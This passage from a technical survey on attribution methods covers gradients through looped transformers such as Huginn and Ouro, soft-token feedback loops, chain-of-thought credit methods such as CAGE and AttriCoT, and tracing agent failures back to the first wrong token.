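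As long as Huginn keeps receiving its input, an early state has little influence on the final answer, whether the new input overwrites the old content or the old content fades on its own. Part of the fading in Huginn's averaged maps therefore reflects a real loss of influence.

Differences between prompts also contribute to the fading. The chain rule holds for any one prompt, but it need not hold for Jacobians averaged over prompts. For example, if both halves of a span of loops multiply a number by 1 for half the prompts and by −1 for the rest, each half's average is zero, but the full span multiplies the number by 1 for every prompt. In Huginn, the product of the two halves' averages had a cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.84 with the average over the full span, compared with 0.94 to 1.00 in Ouro. Huginn's Jacobians must therefore vary between prompts, and the variation in the first half must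 be related to the variation in the second.

### Why the input keeps its influence

Averaged maps that start in the middle of Huginn's core shrink below 0.06 in size within four or five recurrences. Maps that start in the opening layers do not fade, and their size stays between 0.26 and 0.37 from the first opening layer and between 0.54 and 0.77 from the second, whichever recurrence is the target.

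An example from Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, makes the reason easy to see. Let a single number follow

h(t+1) = a·h(t) + c

where c is the input, which the recurrence adds again at every step. With a = 0.5, the derivative of the state after 16 steps with respect to the starting state is 0.5¹⁶, or about 0.000015. The derivative with respect to c is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ⋯, which is almost exactly 2, and the last two additions of c account for three quarters of it.

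For a vector state with the same Jacobian J at every recurrence, and with B as the derivative of one recurrence with respect to the input, the two derivatives after n recurrences are

early state: Jⁿ

re-injected input: B + JB + J²B + ⋯ + Jⁿ⁻¹B

The first terms of the sum have passed through very few recurrences, so they have not decayed, and they are still similar enough across prompts that averaging does not cancel them out.

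Re-injection also protects against directional collapse. If J is diagonal with entries 0.9 and 0.5, and B is the identity, then after 16 recurrences the second direction in Jⁿ is 0.008% as strong as the first. In the sum for the input, the strengths are about 8.1 and 2.0, so the second direction is still about a quarter as strong, and more recurrences would barely change that. Gradient scores for the words of a prompt can therefore stay informative in Huginn while scores for its early recurrences disappear. Ouro receives its input only once, so its gradients for words must pass back through all four loops.

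### Fixed points and the early loops

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for 128 recurrences on 256 school mathematics problems. The three models with re-injected input (Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to loop) quickly settled into a repeating cycle of states, because each layer of the block reached its own fixed point. The smaller Ouro, with 1.4 billion parameters, kept drifting, though 128 loops is far beyond the 4 it normally uses.

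They also tested the architectures with random weights. None of the variants was stable without re-injection. Most were stable with it, but the variant with Ouro's arrangement of normalization layers was not.

Once a model has settled, every recurrence has the same Jacobian, so the long product becomes a power of one matrix. That matrix's eigenvalues then determine decay and collapse, as in a linear network. Wang and Reid's maps for Huginn are consistent with this repetition, since the maps they computed separately for recurrences 8 and 12 had a cosine similarity of 0.9991. Detecting collapse would require applying the angle test described earlier within one prompt.

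If the model has only one fixed point for a given input, the vanished gradient is accurate, because every starting state leads to the same result and even a large change to an early recurrence has no lasting effect. But the gradient would miss the influence of an early state that determines which of several fixed points the model reaches, as may happen in a model that behaves like the tanh unit that stores the sign of its first input. For Huginn, the input replacements fit the single fixed point better, because a state computed from one prompt did not prevent the model from reaching the answer to another, but they cover only six combinations of prompts.

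Settling can also take longer than a model runs. Buehlmaier measured small looped transformers with random weights, in which each recurrence carries over a fixed fraction of the previous state. When that fraction was 30%, the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue had an average magnitude of 0.84, so 16 recurrences reduce the slowest-fading change to about 6% of its original size. When it was 90%, the average was 0.974, and about 66% of the change remains. The Jacobians were also non-normal, and in every such model that settled, a single recurrence could still amplify some changes. One or two in ten of the models had not settled after 20,000 recurrences, though their states stayed bounded.

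A trained model may not use its fixed point at all. In one of Buehlmaier's tasks, a network had to copy a symbol across a gap, but attention could move information only one position per recurrence. Crossing a gap of six positions therefore took seven recurrences. The network always ran for eight recurrences in training, so a copy arrived in time only if it started moving in the first or second, and a faithful attribution has to credit those two recurrences.

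This network answered perfectly after 8 recurrences, got 42% right after 10 and was at chance from 12 onward. The Jacobian's largest eigenvalue was about 0.72 at the fixed point, which suggests rapid forgetting. At the state where the network gave its answer, it was 1.24 for one input and 1.66 for another. A gradient computed along the actual states can therefore preserve the influence of early recurrences, while an estimate based on the fixed point would wrongly make that influence appear negligible. The network had only 32 dimensions. Training with a varying number of recurrences, the method used for Huginn, made the answer last longer.

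### Splitting the influence of training data by loop

Attribution can also trace a model's behavior to its training examples. TracIn, an established method, estimates how much training on example z reduced the loss on a test example z′ by comparing their gradients with respect to the weights:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(wₖ; z) · ∇L(wₖ; z′)

Here L is the loss, wₖ are the weights saved at point k of training and ηₖ is the learning rate at that point. In a looped model, every loop uses the same weights, so the formula gives one score for all loops together.

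Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, split the score. In the unrolled model, the gradient with respect to the looped weights is a sum φ₁ + φ₂ + ⋯, with one term for each loop in which the weights act. The share of loop t is

Iₜ = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(wₖ; z) · φₜ(wₖ; z′)

and the shares add up exactly to the TracIn score for those weights. An example with shares of +3, +1 and −4 in three loops would have a total score of zero, although it affected every loop. By default, the split concerns the loops that process the test example. A more detailed version also splits the training example's gradient, which gives a table with one entry for each pair of loops.

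Storing φₜ for every loop and example would take too much memory, so Kaissis and colleagues compress it with random projections during the backward pass. In a model with about 100 million looped weights, this reduces each φₜ to roughly 98,000 numbers. The compressed scores are correct on average, and their typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the projection's size.

In Sudoku, they linked the benefit of extra loops to influence in late loops. In a looped language model with 330 million parameters, influence grew geometrically from loop to loop, which they take as a sign that the model learns to represent its own progress through the loops. Contraction could produce the same pattern, because each φₜ contains the gradient propagated back from the output to loop t. If every loop shrinks that gradient to 0.7 of its size and nothing else changes, the last of eight loops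 gets about 12 times the share of the first.

The fading of the Jacobian product therefore also shrinks the early loops' shares in the split. A small share for an early loop means slightly changing the weights in that loop alone would barely affect the loss. Training cannot make such a change because all loops use the same weights, but an experimenter could give one loop its own copy, change that copy by a realistic amount and rerun the model. This would show whether the early loops matter as little as their shares suggest.

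## Generated text and chains of thought, where sampling cuts the gradient

A looped transformer passes a vector from each loop to the next, so gradients can be computed back through the loops with the chain rule. A language model generating text instead passes on a single chosen token at each step. It computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the logits z into probabilities with softmax(z/T), where T is the sampling temperature. It then picks a token, at which point the derivative stops, and appends the token to the text before starting again.

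Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has probability 0.4. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks A if the number is below 0.6. If it draws 0.3, it picks A, and it would still pick A if A's probability rose to 0.61. For a fixed draw, the choice is a step function of the logits, so its derivative is zero except at the jump, where it is undefined. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, has the same problem.

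Researchers therefore compute gradients on finished text. They feed the prompt and the model's full output back into the model as fixed tokens, then backpropagate from the answer. The gradient reaches earlier text through attention, either directly or through the hidden states of the tokens in between, but not through the choice of those tokens.

For example, a prompt might say that three boxes hold four pens each, and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "The answer is 12". With five pens per box, it would have written 15. But the gradient treats the first "12" as fixed, so if the model copies its answer from there, the word "four" gets hardly any credit. This score can correctly describe how the model reads the finished text but still poorly explain why the answer is 12.

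Holding the tokens fixed also limits the horizon in a transformer. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones within a layer, and a path from the prompt to the answer then continues in the layer above. The path crosses at most as many layers as the model has, whether the text in between has 100 tokens or 10,000. A longer chain of thought therefore adds paths but does not lengthen the Jacobian product, although it does in a recurrent language model such as Mamba.

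The average result over many generations has a derivative that includes the effect of token choice. Suppose the model picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the final answer is right 90% of the time after A and 20% of the time after B, so the overall accuracy is 62%. At a temperature of 1, raising A's logit by a small amount ε raises its probability by 0.6 × 0.4 × ε, which raises accuracy by 0.24 × 0.7 × ε, or about 0.17ε. The likelihood-ratio estimate from the section on simulators can measure this effect, but it needs many generations. Backpropagation through one finished text leaves the effect out.

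### Feeding back a mixture of tokens

Some recent methods avoid the choice. Soft Thinking feeds back the average of the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the embedding of one token. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a simple loop of this kind, mainly in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by one vector x, and the next x is

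F(x) = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + ⋯

where pᵢ is the probability of token i and eᵢ is its embedding. F is smooth, so the full Jacobian product exists. For models that use the same embeddings for input and output, the Jacobian of one step is

(1/T) · C · J

J is the Jacobian of the network's final hidden state with respect to x, and C is the covariance matrix of the token embeddings under the probabilities p.

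The matrix C can cause directional collapse on its own. If only two tokens compete, with probabilities p and 1 − p and embeddings that differ by d, then C = p(1 − p)ddᵀ. An output with gradient r after the step has this gradient before it:

[p(1 − p)/T] · (d·r) · Jᵀd

The output affects only the number d·r, so a single step makes all attributions parallel. With m competing tokens, at most m − 1 directions remain after a step.

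By the same formula, the derivative usually disappears as the loop approaches greedy decoding. If one token's logit leads the other's by 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 reduces the factor p(1 − p)/T from 0.20 to 0.0005. If the two logits are tied, the same change raises it from 0.25 to 2.5. At low temperatures, small changes have almost no effect except near a tie, where they can have a large one.

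Jones measured the collapse directly. In a single step, the second-largest singular value was between 11% and 90% of the largest, but over twelve chaotic steps it fell to 0.03%. At three chaotic settings, the largest Lyapunov exponent was between 0.11 and 0.42 per step, and the next three were between −0.82 and −2.01, so gradients through this loop explode while collapsing onto one direction. If the rates are steady, the gap of at least 0.93 between the first two exponents would shrink the second direction to less than 0.01% of the first within about ten steps.

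Chaos in the loop does not have to show in the text. At one setting, with a temperature of about 1.55 and a fixed "hostility" vector added to the model's internal states, the most likely tokens repeated the same seven-token cycle for all 2,000 measured steps. The largest exponent was nevertheless 0.091 per step. Over 100 steps, a small change to the state therefore grows by a factor of

exp(0.091 × 100) = exp(9.1) ≈ 9,000

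The growth is visible only in the probabilities. At one position in the cycle, a double line break was always chosen, with a probability that wandered between 0.235 and 0.254 without repeating. A gradient from that probability to the state 100 steps earlier would typically be enormous, and it would be correct for a small enough change. But it would explain only a fluctuation of about two percentage points, which never changed the chosen word. This was the strongest such case. Along the same line of settings, the loop was chaotic at 182 of 1,400 points, and the text repeated exactly at 65 of those 182.

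Jones stresses that ordinary generation is a different system from this loop, where each new vector replaces the last. In real Soft Thinking, the earlier vectors stay in the context, so attention can access them directly and the gradient sums over short and long paths, as in the transformer world models that Ma and colleagues studied.

Continuous feedback was also not clearly more fragile in practice. Jones changed only the batch size, which changes the rounding errors. In three reasoning models, this altered 14.5% to 28.9% of answers with soft tokens and 10.2% to 21.5% with sampled tokens. Nearly all changes occurred on problems where the model had used up its token budget.

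Other models reason by feeding a hidden state back in as input, without generating a token. The full derivative exists for these models too, and GradCuit uses gradients to analyze their latent reasoning states. The angle test for directional collapse would apply to those states unchanged.

### Small disturbances in ordinary text

With discrete tokens, a small disturbance can have no visible effect for a long time and then suddenly cause a large change. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added random vectors of length 0.00025 to 0.0005 to the embedded prompts of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They generated text greedily and compared the hidden states across runs with slightly different starting points.

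In about 90% of the pairs, both runs began by producing the same tokens, and during this stretch the distance between their hidden states could shrink. At some step, they produced different tokens and quickly separated. Exponential curves fitted this pattern badly, so Jaca and colleagues also recorded the number of tokens before the first difference. They conclude that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the largest Lyapunov exponent.

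They then limited how far back attention could look. With a window of one token, the runs never diverged. With very small windows, they diverged almost immediately. With medium windows, they stayed together because identical new tokens filled the window and pushed out the disturbed prompt before any difference appeared. With large windows, the prompt stayed in the window and the runs diverged after a delay. This is good evidence that attention carries the disturbance forward. The disturbance's growth rate is harder to interpret, because the disturbances were about as small as the rounding errors the study found in the model's 16-bit arithmetic.

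In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (November 2026), Farid reviewed about 200 papers and wrote that the Lyapunov exponent of generation has not been measured for language models. Farid lists the full spectrum, which would show how many directions expand, as an open problem. A summary table in the review marks the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and Jones. The two statements are compatible if "divergence" means only that runs separate. Jaca and colleagues observed separation without a reliable rate, and Jones measured rates in a loop without discrete tokens.

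For a discrete choice, the logit gap between the chosen token and its closest competitor is the more useful quantity. Under greedy decoding, a change to the input alters the token only if it closes that gap. Farid measured gaps in GPT-2 while the model was stuck repeating a phrase. The smallest gap in each repetition grew at first, then levelled off at a median of 4.2. At a temperature of 0.5, a competitor 4.2 logits behind is exp(−8.4), or about 1/4,400, times as likely to be sampled as the repeated token.

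Raising the temperature when a repetition began cut the share of generations that fell into exact loops from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the outputs were still repetitive. Farid attributes this to the repeated text that remains in the context. Early tokens can therefore keep influencing a long generation without a slow mode to preserve them, because the model can read them again at every step.

### CAGE and credit that passes through written steps

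Many attribution methods for generated text score the prompt separately for each sentence being explained, then add up the scores. This leaves out any influence that passes through earlier generated sentences. CAGE, a method introduced by Walker and Ewetz (2025) in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, includes that influence.

CAGE first uses an ordinary attribution method to score every earlier sentence for its influence on each generated one. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to one. If A is the matrix of these direct influences, the total influence is

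A + A² + A³ + ⋯ = A(I − A)⁻¹

The term A² counts paths with one generated sentence in between, A³ counts paths with two, and so on. The sum ends after finitely many terms because influence only runs forward in the text.

Here is an example with two prompt sentences and three generated steps. Each row gives the direct influences on one step.

| | Prompt sentence 1 | Prompt sentence 2 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
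|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | | |
| Step 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | |
| Step 3, the answer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The direct scores for the answer are tied at 0.05. To include the indirect paths, start with step 2. Sentence 1 gets 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.58 of its credit, and sentence 2 gets the other 0.42. For the answer, sentence 1 gets

0.05 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.58 ≈ 0.62

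and sentence 2 gets 0.38. Most of the answer's credit therefore goes to sentence 1, although the answer hardly uses that sentence directly.

The scores here depend on all the paths. Read literally, the formula that Walker and Ewetz give for a single token includes only paths with at most one intermediate step. It would give the two sentences scores of 0.28 and 0.30, which reverses their order, and the scores would no longer add up to one. The matrix formula does not have this problem.

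### Do long chains concentrate credit?

CAGE, like attention rollout, multiplies non-negative matrices whose rows sum to one, so its explanations for different steps can also become nearly identical. In the example, sentence 1's share is 0.80 for step 1, 0.58 for step 2 and 0.62 for step 3. If each further step draws half of its credit from each of the two steps before it, the difference between neighboring steps halves every time and is about 0.001 by step 8. Every step after that gets practically the same split between the two prompt sentences, regardless of its content.

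Credit does not always merge. A step that draws directly on the prompt again adds new direct credit, and two lines of reasoning that never refer to each other keep their credit separate. When merging does happen, it may be correct, since two conclusions drawn from the same intermediate results share their sources. But CAGE counts an influence that makes a step less likely as zero, so its rules can also merge credit when the model's own influences remain distinct, as the z⁺ rule did in image classifiers.

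Walker and Ewetz defend this choice by arguing that negative scores would keep changing sign and cancel as they pass along the chain, and they report that allowing negative scores made the explanations less faithful. They cite layer-wise relevance propagation and Guided Backpropagation as precedents. Sixt and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation collapse.

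Normalization also discards the absolute size of the influences. Raw influences of 2 and 1 give the same shares as 0.02 and 0.01, so all of a sentence's credit still goes back to the prompt even if the model would have written that sentence after almost any prompt.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and five base methods. In one test, the models solved arithmetic word problems that included irrelevant sentences. A coverage score counted how many of the relevant sentences received roughly equal shares of the attribution. CAGE improved this score in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The table shows the results for two base methods.

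| Method | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, direct only | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients with CAGE | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Sentence removal, direct only | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Sentence removal with CAGE | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The gains are large for sentence removal and small or absent for integrated gradients. The coverage score also rewards an even spread of credit, which averaging over many paths tends to produce whether or not the model used the sentences equally.

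The deletion tests are better evidence. They removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE beat direct attribution in all 80 comparisons in the main results, by 16% on average for the word problems and by 11% for two other datasets. These tests show that including indirect paths helps find important prompt sentences. A test for collapse would compare the prompt scores of several unrelated generated sentences in the same text, then rerun the model to check whether they really depend on the same parts of the prompt.

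FlashTrace also follows credit recursively through the intermediate tokens. Recursion of this kind is open to the same check.

### Removing one sentence at a time

An alternative is to remove a sentence and see which later sentences become less likely. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do this with a method called AttriCoT. They split the prompt and the output into units, such as sentences, remove each unit in turn and run the model on the remaining text. For each later unit, they record the average log-probability per token, and then fit a linear model:

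log-probability of unit t ≈ γ + sum of the scores of the earlier units still present

One run per unit is enough to score all pairs, because each run gives the log-probabilities of all later units. With single removals and no penalty on the scores, the linear model fits the data exactly, and each score is the drop in log-probability after removing that unit. The linear model becomes useful when some runs remove two units together.

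To test the scores, Wei and colleagues removed up to 20% of the earlier units, highest scores first, and measured the fall in log-probability. They compared AttriCoT with Thought Anchors, an earlier method that masks sentences and measures changes in the whole distribution over tokens. They also compared it with asking language models to rank the units. The table shows the area under the resulting curve for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with higher values being better. The first three models are distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning models.

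| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Thought Anchors, better version | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Best ranking by a language model | 136 | 154 | 62 | 72 |

AttriCoT led the better version of Thought Anchors by 3% to 19%. It also led in almost every case on four other datasets, but on logic puzzles with Qwen3-8B, Thought Anchors was ahead, 292.4 to 291.7, a difference well within the error.

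The comparison favors AttriCoT because the test measures the same drop in log-probability as its scores. Its large advantage over the language models' own rankings is more informative. The models' rankings of which steps mattered poorly predicted the effect of removing them, even when a model ranked steps from its own reasoning.

AttriCoT makes finite changes, so it can detect effects that a gradient misses because of saturation. But it keeps the rest of the text fixed, so, like a gradient, it misses effects that pass through the choice of tokens. In the pen example, removing the prompt sentence leaves "3 × 4 = 12" in place, and the answer may stay just as likely. Letting the model write a new continuation after each change would capture these effects, but Wei and colleagues avoid this because it takes much more computation.

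Their scores also show that the influence of prompt sentences, relative to that of all earlier text, was high at the start of the output and then fell. It rose again between the middle and about four fifths of the way through, with the rise coming later for harder problems. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models were checking their answers against the question. Whatever the reason, the prompt's renewed influence counteracts the merging described above.

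### Why an agent made the wrong move

An agent's record also contains tool calls and their results, and no derivative passes through an outside tool. Suppose an agent looks up the wrong person, receives that person's address and sends an email there. Attribution traces the address in the email to the tool result, from which the agent copied it correctly. The mistake was in the search, so the explanation has to start from that first wrong decision.

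Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, set up their study of failures this way. They looked for the earliest token at which a model left a correct course, and for an alternative token that would have kept it on course. They then explained the difference

logit of the wrong token − logit of the better token

with AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for transformers that needs only one modified backward pass. This is the subtraction that avoided directional collapse in the earlier two-unit example. It also explains the gap that an input would have to close to change the decision.

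Suitable pairs of tokens were hard to find. Four language models proposed the first wrong token, and human annotators checked the proposals that at least two models agreed on. Replacing the wrong token with the better one had to lead to a correct continuation. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the better token's by more than 1, which made the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Share with a suitable pair | Average input length in tokens |
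|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Long agent tasks | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

About 196 of the 926 failures qualified, including 51 of the 300 agent failures. Tan and colleagues conclude that attribution gives informative signals in some failures but is not universally applicable. Their conclusion covers failures that suit the method, because changing one token was enough to repair them. In the other 83% of the agent failures, they found no pair that met all their conditions. There may have been several possible first mistakes or none, or the right token may not have been enough to recover. In such cases, a gradient from a single decision has no obvious starting point.

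The search for a better token is an intervention through the route that the gradient misses. The researchers change one choice, let the model continue and see whether the outcome changes. They then use attribution to trace that choice back through the context, which averages more than twelve thousand tokens in the agent tasks. The reruns test whether the choice mattered, and the backward pass suggests what in the context led to it. To confirm the suggestion, the researchers would still have to change the highlighted part of the context and check whether the model picks the better token.
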